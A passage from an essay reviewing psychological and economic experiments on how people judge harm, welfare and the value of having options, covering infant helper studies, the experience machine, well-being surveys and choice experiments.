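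This fits McMahan's view that a baby has only a weak tie to its future, and it fits an option-based account that counts only present goals. But people may find the torture of a baby especially horrifying. Gray and Wegner (2009) observe in *Moral typecasting* that people often see a child as more sensitive to harm than an adult. Because the students gave only one answer for both crimes, they could have thought the baby's death as bad as the accountant's, or worse, and still leaned towards torture.

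In the 2007 survey, respondents' wish to save a character from destruction rose with both agency and experience, and they generally valued a character more the closer its mind seemed to an adult human's. The plain deprivation account doesn't predict this, because the fetus and the baby had the most years to lose. But the survey wasn't designed to study age, and a frog, a dead woman and a robot affected the correlations as much as the baby did.

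Neither study had participants rank deaths by age. A direct test would describe people who die painlessly at, say, one month, ten, twenty, fifty and eighty, and ask how bad each death was *for the person who died*. Without that last phrase, participants might think of the parents' grief or the children left behind. The plain deprivation account predicts that the ratings should fall steadily with age, provided that the years each person lost would have been equally good. McMahan's account predicts that they should rise at first and fall later. Asking participants how strongly each victim was tied to his or her future would show whether the strength of that tie explains the rise.

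### Help on a hill

Well-known evidence that people care about others' goals comes from babies. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed six- and ten-month-olds a character that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One puppet, the helper, pushed the climber up the hill, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. When offered both puppets, most babies reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral puppet, and the neutral puppet to the hinderer.

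The climber loses only the chance to reach the top and isn't hurt in any obvious way. If babies dislike the hinderer for that reason, a concern with blocked goals may be one of the earliest parts of moral judgment, which would support the option-based account.

The result is in serious doubt. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that babies like whichever puppet they associate with the climber's cheerful bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that their preference depends on whether the climber gazes towards its goal. But when Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

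ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, carried out a much larger replication. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and included 567 of them in the analysis. The babies were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 percent chose the helper. Other babies saw the puppets push a lifeless object, and 55.85 percent of them chose the puppet that pushed it up. Neither result was reliably different from chance.

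Other experiments may still show that babies notice helping. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that older babies looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and earlier work had suggested that the ball scene produces a larger effect than the hill. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments in which infants' and toddlers' evaluations of two helpers depended on their growing understanding of how actions serve goals. Babies may prefer helpers, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that they do.

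Adults can work out what someone is trying to do by watching them. Their judgments of help and hindrance can be modelled as a comparison between what that person could achieve before and after someone else stepped in. Suppose a climber has a 20 percent chance of reaching the top alone. A push from below raises this to 90 percent, and a push from above lowers it to 5 percent. An observer who infers the goal and sees how each push changes the climber's chances can call the first push help and the second hindrance. When only one goal is considered, this calculation is nearly the same as the one for Turner's attainable utility.

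Yet hindering someone isn't the same as harming them. A goalkeeper hinders the opposing strikers, but nobody thinks she has harmed them. The climber also wants to reach the top *now*, so a desire-satisfaction theorist can explain why blocking the climb is bad without mentioning options. Observers' reactions would favour the option-based account only if they minded the hinderer blocking a path that the climber was never going to take.

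### A favourite mug

Destroying a favourite mug seems worse than destroying one the owner hardly notices, even if both cost the same and hold the same amount of coffee. In *It's personal*, Millar, Starmans and colleagues (2016) tested how much this kind of personal importance affects people's judgments. In one of their stories, spilled paint is about to ruin five posters. Someone can save them by laying a sixth poster in the paint's path, or by blocking the paint so that it runs towards the sixth poster instead. The posters are all cheap and belong to different people. Some participants read that the posters were personally important to their owners, and others read that they weren't.

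The 391 participants rated how acceptable it would be to destroy the sixth object, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They found it less acceptable when the objects were important, and importance explained about 5 percent of the variation not explained by other factors. But importance made a difference only when someone used the object as a shield. When the object's destruction was a side effect of diverting the paint, participants gave about the same ratings whether or not the objects were important.

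A second experiment, with 788 participants and six mugs, gave the same pattern, though the overall effect of importance was smaller, at about 1 percent. Millar and colleagues also varied the price of the mugs, which made no difference.

The owner of a treasured mug loses the same practical uses as the owner of an ordinary one, so counting lost options can't explain why an object's importance affects how harmful people judge its loss to be. An account that considers how much people want things explains this better. This supports Turner's informal idea that bad impact is a loss of ability to get what *we* want, and counts against giving every possible goal equal weight. However, the welfare account explains the result equally well, because people are more distressed when they lose sentimental objects.

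The objects' importance made no difference when the loss was a side effect, which is unsurprising because all six objects became important together. Making them all treasured raised both the loss and the gain, and five owners still benefited for every one who lost out. The extra reluctance to use a treasured object as a shield does need explaining. Millar and colleagues suggest that people see such objects as extensions of their owners, so sacrificing one feels like injuring the owner directly. If so, the experiments are better evidence of when people will accept a trade-off than of how large they think each loss is. Participants also judged only what was "acceptable", which some may have taken to mean legal or polite.

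### Blocking an escape

Some acts harm people by taking away an option. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* discusses a case in which a cart accidentally starts rolling towards Tom, who could get out of the way. John puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, and the cart injures him. In a related case, John removes a rock that would have stopped the cart.

Philosophers have argued about whether, in some cases, a person harms someone or merely allows them to come to harm. In two experiments, Barry and colleagues found evidence that laypeople see such cases as a separate category, *enabling* harm. In a third experiment, participants judged how much the enabler owed the victim afterwards. They treated enabling harm more like doing harm when the enabler was to blame, and more like allowing harm when the enabler was innocent.

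The phrase "enabling harm" suggests that the injury is the harm and that losing the way out only makes it possible, which fits the welfare account. But the researchers chose the word "harm" for the injury, and Tom gets hurt in every case. A more revealing version would have the cart swerve and miss Tom after John has put down the rock. Tom would then have lost only his escape route, for a few seconds, like the audience behind the cinema's locked fire exit. If people still said that John had harmed Tom, they would be counting the lost option itself as a harm.

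### An experiment with pain and options apart

Myers and colleagues separated suffering from death, but death takes away both a person's options and their welfare. A better test would vary pain and the loss of options independently, and would leave out the villain, whose cruelty could affect the answers.

Imagine a man who has a rare reaction to a medicine that his doctor was right to prescribe. In half the versions of the story he spends the night in agony, and in the other half he sleeps through it under sedation. Either way he can do nothing until morning, and the pain leaves no after-effects. Experimenters would combine each kind of night with one of four outcomes:

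- The reaction does no lasting damage.
- It damages his ear so that he can never safely dive, but he has never wanted to.
- It does the same damage to a man who means to dive one day but would never have got round to it.
- It does the same damage to a man who dives every summer and loves it.

In the second and third versions he never learns about the damage, and it has no other effect on him. Participants would rate how much harm he suffered, from 0 to 100, and separately how much worse his life went. They would also say whether anyone did anything wrong, to help check that blame isn't affecting their ratings. The experimenters would need about 400 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference between two versions (a fifth of a standard deviation).

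If people judge harm by lost ability to pursue goals, the agony should add almost nothing to the ratings. If they judge it by lost welfare, the agony should add a lot, and the damaged ear should raise the ratings only for the man who dives, unless participants think that being able to dive is good in itself. The most informative case is the man who never got round to diving. If participants think he suffered more harm than the man with no lasting damage, but say that his life went no worse, they are counting a lost option as a harm in its own right. If they also see no harm to the man who never wanted to dive, they are counting only the loss of options people care about.

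## Experiments on what makes a life seem to go badly

If people judge harm by lost welfare, their ideas about welfare determine what they count as harm. A hedonist, for example, will see no harm in a betrayal that the victim never discovers. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these ideas by describing a life and asking people how well it is going. Their experiments can't show whether people judge harm by welfare, but most of the stories have no wrongdoer, so disapproval is less likely to affect the answers than when people are asked about harm directly.

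### Sad painters and reluctant painters

*The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) tested the three standard theories of welfare together: pleasure, satisfied desires, and objective goods, here represented by professional success. The 1,253 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant read one story about Richard, a painter, an investor or a footballer, and answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well).

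Each story varied happiness, desires or success and was meant to hold the other two fixed. In the happiness story, Richard is a celebrated artist whose fame, depending on the version, makes him happy, leaves him without strong feelings, or makes him sad because he thinks he never lived up to his promise. In the desires story, he always wanted to be a painter, had no real desire to be a painter or anything else, or wanted to be a professional athlete instead. In the success story, a man who loves painting and doesn't care about recognition becomes world famous, has mixed success, or paints so poorly that he has to support himself in other ways.

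| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Satisfied desires | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

All three made a difference, so Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary idea of welfare is pluralistic. For harm, though, the most relevant comparison is between the low and neutral ratings. Being sad instead of indifferent lowered the rating of Richard's life by 1.9 points, and failing instead of having mixed success lowered it by about half a point. But wanting to be an athlete and ending up a painter was rated no worse than having no ambition. Participants thought getting what he wanted improved Richard's life, but they don't seem to have thought a thwarted wish damaged it.

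That is a problem for the view that harm consists of frustrated desires, but the stories may not be comparable. Sad Richard is sad all his life, whereas the reluctant painter may have stopped thinking about athletics years ago. Sad Richard also believes he fell short of his promise, so some participants may have judged his life to be worse because of a failed goal as well as his sadness.

### A ballet teacher and a star

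In a second study, Bronsteen and colleagues gave 1,128 people stories in which happiness conflicted with desires or success. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and goes bowling with her friends at weekends. She is cheerful from morning to night, but she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and would still choose that life. In the opposite story, Jenny is the famous ballerina, with the life she always wanted and would choose again, but she doesn't enjoy the work and feels bad from the moment she wakes up. Other participants read about a doctor or a business owner.

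Across the three professions, happy people who hadn't got what they wanted scored 5.57, and unhappy people who had got it scored 3.71. When happiness conflicted with success instead, happy but unsuccessful people scored 5.02, and unhappy but successful people scored 3.89.

Bronsteen and colleagues warn that these gaps aren't decisive, because the star may be more miserable than she is satisfied. They put more weight on a regression, which estimates how closely one rating follows another when the rest stay the same. Participants had also rated how happy each character was, whether she got what she wanted, and how successful her life was. In the stories about happiness and desires, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived happiness was associated with a rise of 0.66 standard deviations in how well the life seemed to be going, compared with 0.09 for getting what she wanted and 0.18 for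 success. In the stories about happiness and success, the figures were 0.57 for happiness, 0.41 for getting what she wanted and 0.20 for success.

Happiness mattered most in both sets of stories, but the importance of desires varied greatly between them, so the figure of 0.09 is a poor guide to how much people care about desires in general. The regression would also be misleading if some participants took "How well is Jenny's life going for her?" to mean "How happy is Jenny?" Bronsteen and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the stories describe happiness in very different words, but they can't rule it out.

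A defender of the desire-satisfaction theory could also deny that the star has what she wants. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) asked 252 people to list the six most important things they wanted in life. Happiness was among the most common answers, along with family, health, love and money. If the star is like them, one of her most important desires is unmet, even if the story says she got the life she wanted.

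Most philosophers who hold a desire theory count only the desires people would have if they knew the facts. A thirsty man who drinks liquid soap because he thinks it is lemonade gets what he wants, but he is no better off. Bronsteen and colleagues didn't test this version, though they point out that the desires in their stories don't seem to rest on mistakes.

### Getting what you want and being able to get it

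Satisfying a desire is different from being able to pursue it, as the case of the parent and her faraway child showed. None of the stories about Richard or Jenny changed what the character *could* do while keeping everything else the same, so these results are not evidence against the option-based account.

Participants may have made their own assumptions about each woman's options. A famous dancer could probably leave Paris and open a small studio, whereas a small-town teacher can't become famous just by deciding to. If participants assumed this, they gave the lower rating to the woman with more options. But they may instead have imagined the famous dancer as trapped by constant pressure to do her job well and impress other celebrities.

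A better test would describe two equally happy teachers with the same small-town life, except that one has a standing invitation from a Paris company that she will never accept. If participants thought her life was going better than the other's, they would be treating an unused option as part of welfare.

### A man whose friends despise him

Nagel thought betrayal was a misfortune even for a man who never found out. Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested a similar case in 2019, in studies that Bronsteen and colleagues describe. Their character is cheerful and satisfied with his life, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated how happy he was, how well he was doing, or whether he had a good or enviable life, depending on the study, both before and after learning of the deception.

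The man's feelings affected participants' answers most, whichever question they were asked. The deception affected judgments of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than judgments of whether he was "happy". In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron paired good or bad feelings with good or bad circumstances. The circumstances had a sizeable effect on judgments of well-being, but the feelings had a much larger one.

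Haybron's earlier surveys had suggested a larger role for circumstances. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), a blog post, people said a man who was deluded about his catastrophic life was happy but did not have well-being. Haybron called his early methods "primitive" in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, so the later studies deserve more weight. They suggest that people think things you don't know about can harm you, but much less than feeling miserable would. On the option-based account, the deception could harm the man because it stops him from looking for better friends, but his unmet desire for real friendship explains the harm more simply.

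The wording of the question also affects what these studies measure. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron asked 283 people to compare pairs of equally cheerful characters, such as a plantation owner whose slaves live in cruel conditions and a doctor who cures people. About three-quarters thought the two men were equally happy and doing equally well, but only a small minority thought they led equally good lives. A question about a "good life" therefore partly measures moral approval. The result fits Feinberg's view that corrupting a man makes him a worse person without necessarily harming him.

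### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. A user would feel as if she were making friends or working on a great novel, but she would really be floating in a tank while electrodes stimulated her brain. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this as proof that welfare involves more than pleasure.

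The machine also separates feelings from options, because a person in the tank still has feelings but can no longer do anything in the outside world. On the option-based account, plugging in is therefore nearly as bad as dying, unless all the person's goals are about how life feels.

Most people do refuse to enter the machine. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students preferred to stay in reality. But the philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13 percent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and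 50 percent when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, and in his scenario leaving the machine could also mean losing everyone they knew. Weijers tried to remove the bias without creating the opposite one. In his version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. About 55 percent of students said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 percent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

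Status quo bias explains only part of that difference. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the gap of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Sixteen points came from removing distracting details from Nozick's story, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 12 from making both lives equally familiar.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could recommend it even if they also valued reality. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. However, Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. That makes it hard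 to believe that most of them cared only about how life feels.

They could have cared about contact with reality, real relationships or the ability to act, because Boris would lose all three in the machine. Relationships seem to be a large part of the explanation. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to enter a machine, and 42 percent said yes. Another 101 people read that their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were out of reach, and 68 percent of them said yes.

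There is less evidence about the ability to act. In an earlier version of Boris's story, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions and strove for their goals, while in the later version they only felt as if they did. About 60 percent of students chose the machine for Boris in the earlier version, and 55 percent did in the later one. The groups took part in different years, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. But the gap should have been much larger if people thought welfare consisted mostly of being able to pursue goals.

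An experiment with a pill gives the option-based account a little more support. Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who takes the pill can still see friends and finish a real novel. But a pill is more familiar than a tank, and people who take it stay in touch with reality, so the increase may have little to do with options.

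### Philosophers and people in other countries

Philosophers seem to disagree with the public about welfare. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of those who answered the question about well-being, 53 percent accepted an objective list theory, 19 percent accepted desire satisfaction and only 13 percent accepted hedonism. Respondents could accept more than one theory.

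The philosophers and the public probably disagree less than they seem to. The philosophers were choosing between theories, while Bronsteen's participants were judging particular lives. An objective list can also include pleasure. A list that ranked happiness first, followed by success and getting what you want, would fit the public's answers better than hedonism, which gives no weight to success or satisfied desires in themselves.

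Bronsteen's participants were probably mostly American, and people elsewhere may care less about happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that trying to be as happy as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. But research in Japan suggests that the link between happiness and a good life isn't only American. In *Evaluating others’ well-being*, Saito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 6,000 people there to rate the lives of fictional celebrities, described in about 1,200 biographies. Ratings of how happy a life was and how good it was had a correlation of 0.83. Personal hardships lowered both ratings, especially happiness, while career success raised both. But the biographies didn't separate feelings from circumstances, so they can't show which mattered more.

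People may also mean more by "happiness" than pleasant feelings. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports that when 2,799 adults in 12 countries defined the word, they most often mentioned inner harmony and relationships with family and others. The stories about Jenny vary her relationships along with her feelings. The happy ballet teacher goes bowling with friends, while the miserable star spends her weekends trying to impress acquaintances, so some of the sympathy for the star may have been for her loneliness.

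## Surveys and choices that show what options are worth to people

The stories about Richard and Jenny don't show how much people care about having options. Economists have studied this more directly, some by asking people to choose between small increases in two good things, and others by testing whether people will give up money to keep an option.

### Options against happiness and pain

In *Web Appendix to “Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction”*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013) describe collecting 136 "aspects" of well-being, mostly from the work of economists, psychologists and philosophers, including Sen and Nussbaum. The aspects include health, feeling happy and freedom from pain. Another is having "many options and possibilities" in life and being free to choose among them.

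They then gave 4,608 American adults a series of imaginary choices. For example, Option 1 might give you many more options in life over the next four years, while Option 2 would give you much more freedom from pain, with everything else equal. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "much prefer Option 1" to "much prefer Option 2". A computer randomly picked the aspects of life that each choice involved, sometimes as many as six. From about 50,000 answers, the economists could estimate how much people's preference for an option increased when it offered more of each aspect.

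In other choices, participants imagined voting on a national policy that would change these aspects for everybody. The table gives some of the results, with each aspect's rank among the 108 that appeared in both kinds of choice.

| Aspect | Weight in personal choices (rank) | Weight in policy votes (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
| Health | 0.42 (3) | 0.29 (6) |
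| Many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 (9) | 0.35 (1) |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 (11) | 0.18 (53) |
| Feeling independent and self-sufficient | 0.29 (15) | 0.23 (25) |
| Sense of control over your life | 0.27 (28) | 0.24 (20) |
| Feeling happy | 0.26 (39) | 0.23 (24) |
| Freedom from pain | 0.24 (49) | 0.26 (10) |

A weight of 0.32 means that moving a "much higher" rating from one option to the other shifts the average answer by 32 percent of the scale.

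People seem to value having options more than feeling happy or being free of pain, which supports the option-based account, but the ranks exaggerate the differences. In the choice between more options and less pain, the weights predict an average answer of 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08 in favour of options. The economists scored "slightly prefer" as 0.14 and "much prefer" as 1, so the predicted average is only about half of a slight preference.

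The first-place ranking in the policy votes also depends on which participants are included. When Benjamin and colleagues left out early participants, who had missed some aspects because of a programming error, having options fell only to second, just behind people being moral and living by their values. In personal choices, men and women gave having options almost the same weight.

The weights also describe small changes from people's current situations. Most participants were presumably not in much pain, so slightly less pain wouldn't have changed their lives much. Someone in agony would answer very differently, and these results don't measure how bad a night of agony is compared with permanently losing an option.

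Having options may have done so well in the policy votes because people voting on what everyone in the country should have often don't know what the others want. Giving people more options avoids having to decide for them. That is a good reason to value other people's options even if you think options matter only because of what people do with them.

### Family, money and health

Three of the same economists studied the question again with new co-authors and a better method. In *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), participants first rated each aspect of their own lives over the past year from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to those ratings. In one example, a participant chooses between an improvement in her family's happiness and an improvement in how much others honour her culture and traditions.

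Suppose the first would rise by 3 points and the second by 6, and she takes the first. Then a point of family happiness must be worth more than twice as much to her as a point of honoured traditions. In general, she picks aspect 1 over aspect 2 if

value per point of aspect 1 × points gained > value per point of aspect 2 × points gained

People make mistakes and change their minds, so the economists used a statistical model that allows for inconsistent answers. Their main estimates cover 126 aspects and come from 574,282 choices by 896 people on Mechanical Turk.

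Family, money and health ranked highest. A point of "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much to parents as a point of the average aspect, while a point of satisfaction with life was worth only about twice the average. The top ten aspects listed by Benjamin and colleagues all concern family or other loved ones. Having many options isn't among them, although participants judged it in the same words as in the earlier survey (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”*). The only top-ten aspect that describes the participant's own abilities is being able to protect loved ones, which ranks ninth.

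The later list has many more entries about children, partners and relatives, which push everything else down, so it doesn't show that people had stopped caring about options. Money and health are also what Feinberg called welfare interests, which people need whatever their aims are. Someone who counts possible goals would therefore expect people to value both very highly. But poverty and illness also make people miserable, so a defender of the welfare account would expect the same.

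The importance of children's health is harder to explain on the option-based account. Parents surely want a sick child to be well mainly for her own sake, even though her illness also limits what they can do. They would still want this if she lived far away and they could do nothing to help. Feinberg's view that anyone who maims a child also harms the child's loving parents fits this result better.

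Both surveys rely on what people say they would choose, and people may give answers that make them look good. In the earlier survey, power over others and social status had negative weights, as if people wanted less of them. In the later one, Benjamin and colleagues asked participants whether people would understate how much they wanted each aspect because wanting it looks bad. The answers accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in the estimated values, and correcting for them left the ranking much the same. That is reassuring about children's health but less so about freedom, because Americans may admire a love of freedom so much that few notice when they overstate their own.

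The surveys also differ in whose freedom they concern. In the later study's follow-up surveys, participants judged national matters, such as whether they could trust the courts, by imagining two copies of Earth that differed in one respect. They had to choose which copy to live on with their loved ones, while ignoring effects on everybody else. This partly explains why national matters came near the bottom, whereas freedom from corruption and abuse of power had the largest weight in the earlier policy votes.

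### As a means, and for its own sake

Suppose a traveller can pay extra for a ticket that lets her change her flight. She thinks there is a one in five chance that she will need to, and changing would then save her £100. The option is worth 0.2 × £100 = £20 to her as a means. If she understands all this, doesn't mind taking risks, and would still pay £30 for the option, the other £10 needs a different explanation. Perhaps she just likes knowing that she could change her mind.

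Economists usually count only the £20 because they value a set of options by its best option alone, as Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues explain in *Freedom Counts*. The alternative view is that freedom of choice also has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake. Sen thought this freedom could be part of a person's well-being whatever she chose, and John Stuart Mill argued that people develop judgment and self-control by making choices.

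The welfare account can explain the £20, so only the other £10 could support the option-based account.

In principle, the surveys isolate the intrinsic value of having options. Participants were told to assume that nothing else would change, so anyone who followed the instruction exactly was choosing to have more options even though they would make her no happier, healthier or richer. Probably few people managed this, because someone who imagines having many more possibilities in life will naturally imagine a better job or a nicer place to live. Benjamin and colleagues recognised the problem when they compiled the list. They thought people might like to feel they had many options, even if they never used them or didn't really have them, but also that having many options indicates how much else a person can get.

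### Paying to keep a choice

In 2004, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published experiments with a computer game in which players click on doors to enter rooms, then click inside them to earn money. Players have a limited number of clicks, so switching rooms uses up clicks that could have earned money. In one version, a door shrinks while the player is elsewhere and eventually disappears unless she goes back to click on it.

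Players switched rooms much more when the doors could disappear, and they gave up money to keep doors open even when those doors seemed of little interest to them. They still did this with more practice and more information about what the rooms paid. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the unused passport, because the players paid to keep options they had little use for.

Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggests that players disliked losing a door more than they wanted flexibility, which supports the idea that people mind losing options as such. But the players also watched each door shrink, which could have made them anxious about losing it. A man who never finds out that his passport is invalid has no such experience. Most of us would also call the players' behaviour a mistake, so it is a doubtful guide to what is good or bad for them.

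Other experiments test whether people value control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. To separate a wish for control from overconfidence, they also asked participants how likely each person was to be right. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 65 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected winnings to stay in control.

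This is evidence that people will give up money for something else, but betting on yourself doesn't give you more options than betting on your partner. Participants may have wanted the credit for winning, or enjoyed answering a question more when something depended on it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) came closer to measuring the value of a choice itself. One participant could either make a decision that affected both her own earnings and a partner's, or hand the decision over. They found the point at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. At that point, each option amounted to a lottery with its own chances of winning various sums. Later they offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and asked how much sure money each was worth to her.

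If a participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over, and cared only about the money, she should have valued the two resulting lotteries equally. If she valued the lottery from keeping it at £10 and the one from handing it over at £11.70, having the decision must have been worth £1.70 to her. Most participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision more highly, by about 17 percent on average. So people will give up money to make a decision themselves, even when they gain nothing else by it.

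It is less clear what they are paying for. Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate three possible motives: wanting freedom, wanting power over someone else, and not wanting someone else to interfere in one's own outcomes. They found evidence only for the last. If that is right, people dislike having another person decide for them, and they might care much less if chance took the same decision away. This would also explain why the thugs who kept Kim at home seem to have harmed him, while a snowdrift that kept him there would not have.

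### When people would rather not choose

Mont, Isham and Elf (2026), in *Myth 4*, a book chapter about consumption, argue that too many choices can leave people stuck and dissatisfied. If they are right, people don't value every option for its own sake. The best-known evidence comes from a Californian grocery shop, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall with either 6 or 24 jams. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30 percent later bought a jar when there were 6 jams, compared with 3 percent when there were 24.

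The evidence for choice overload is much weaker than its fame suggests. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) concluded that large assortments put people off mainly under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like.

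Choosing a jam also takes effort, and a shopper who walks away may be avoiding the effort without minding that the jams are there. Le Lec and Tarroux asked participants more directly what sets of options were worth to them. Many valued a set at less than its best option alone. To them, the extra options had negative value, which makes no sense if every lost option is a harm. A defender of the option-based account could say that these people feared choosing badly and would have welcomed the extra options if choosing had been effortless.

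Some choices are so painful that people may be better off without them. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents about decisions on whether to end a baby's life support, and ran experiments in which participants imagined being in that position. People felt worse when they made the decision themselves than when a doctor made it. But participants who disliked making the decision also resented giving it up.

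People can apparently want an option, suffer from having it, and object to anyone who takes it away. This is hard to explain with a simple version of either account. If harm is only lost welfare, taking the decision away from these parents could spare them harm, and their resentment would have to be weighed against the relief. If harm is only lost options, it is hard to see why having the choice should hurt so much.

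### Taking away other people's options

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. It is a useful test because it can take away an option while making someone's life go better, which counts as harm under one of the two accounts but not the other.

In 2023, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues reported two large experiments with members of the American public. Each participant learned that another person had misunderstood the available options and was about to choose something that person didn't really want. Some participants could prevent the mistake by taking away the person's freedom to choose, and others by giving the person the right information. Only a minority of the first group took away the choice, while a large majority of the second provided the information, whether or not the misunderstanding was the person's own fault.

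Many Americans will let a stranger get something worse rather than take away the stranger's choice. If they had cared only about the stranger's outcome, both kinds of help should have been about equally popular. But they may have thought that the choice was none of their business. Ripstein would say that taking it away wrongs the stranger whether or not it causes harm, and the participants only had to decide whether to step in, not whether doing so would harm the stranger.

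People are more willing to restrict others when they disapprove of what others might choose. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let participants decide which payments another person could choose from. Many removed the option to get a smaller sum sooner, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the other person would benefit. Participants seemed to want others to live up to the standards they aspired to themselves. Protecting others from temptations that the participants themselves found hard to resist was not their main motive.

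These participants evidently didn't regard losing an option as a serious harm if they thought the option was bad, and Raz would agree with them. Counting all options equally would describe their judgments poorly, because it would give the impatient option as much weight as the patient one.

### Wanting more options and minding their loss

Wanting something is different from being harmed by not getting it. Most people would like more money, but few would say that their employer harms them by not doubling their salary. In the same way, people can want more options without thinking that anyone harms them by not providing them. A survey about gains is therefore mostly evidence about benefits rather than harms.

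People might also value a gain and a loss of the same size differently. Surveys about gains understate how much people mind losing options if losing one hurts more than gaining one pleases, as the experiment with disappearing doors suggests. But the surveys could also overstate it if people soon get used to having fewer options, which studies of people who have actually lost something could test.

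Having "many options" is also different from having any particular one. Someone with a good income and a car may value her freedom in general highly and hardly care if one train line closes. The woman who has no wish to travel could honestly rate her freedom at 90 out of 100 both before and after the clerk cancels her passport. Multiplying the value of a point by the number of points she lost would then value her loss at zero.

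Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue that people's choices can't reveal how they feel when someone else restricts their options. If an experimenter offers a diner a long menu or a short one and she takes the short one, she has restricted herself. She may feel differently if a waiter crosses out half the dishes, but the experimenter can't learn this by letting her choose, because then the restriction would be her own decision again. Choices also can't reveal anything about a loss that someone never notices, since people have to know about an option before they can pay to keep it.

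In roughly half of the later survey's trade-offs, both aspects got worse, and participants chose which decline they would rather accept. Benjamin and colleagues combined these answers with the answers about improvements to estimate a single value for each aspect. Separate estimates for losses and improvements would show whether people care more about keeping the options they have than about gaining new ones. But choosing to lose a little comfort rather than a little freedom only shows which loss a participant minds more, not whether she would call either one a harm.

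## How people feel after losing abilities and options

Jurors, survey respondents and readers of short stories mostly judge losses they have never suffered. People who have lost an ability, a job or a choice can describe what it was like, and researchers have followed some of them for years. If the option-based account explains what makes victims feel harmed, blocked goals should hurt for roughly as long as they stay blocked.

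### Blocked goals and bad feelings

According to appraisal theories of emotion, what people feel about an event depends on how they interpret (appraise) it, especially what it means for their goals. A cancelled train may infuriate a woman travelling to a job interview but delight one who was dreading a visit to her in-laws. Turner similarly argued that a traffic jam matters only to commuters who are late.

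*Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined the results of 251 research reports that measured people's appraisals and emotions. The table gives the average correlations for five appraisals. A minus sign means that people who agreed more with the statement felt less of the emotion.

| How the person sees the situation | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
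| It is consistent with what I wanted | 0.56 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| An obstacle stands between me and my goal | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
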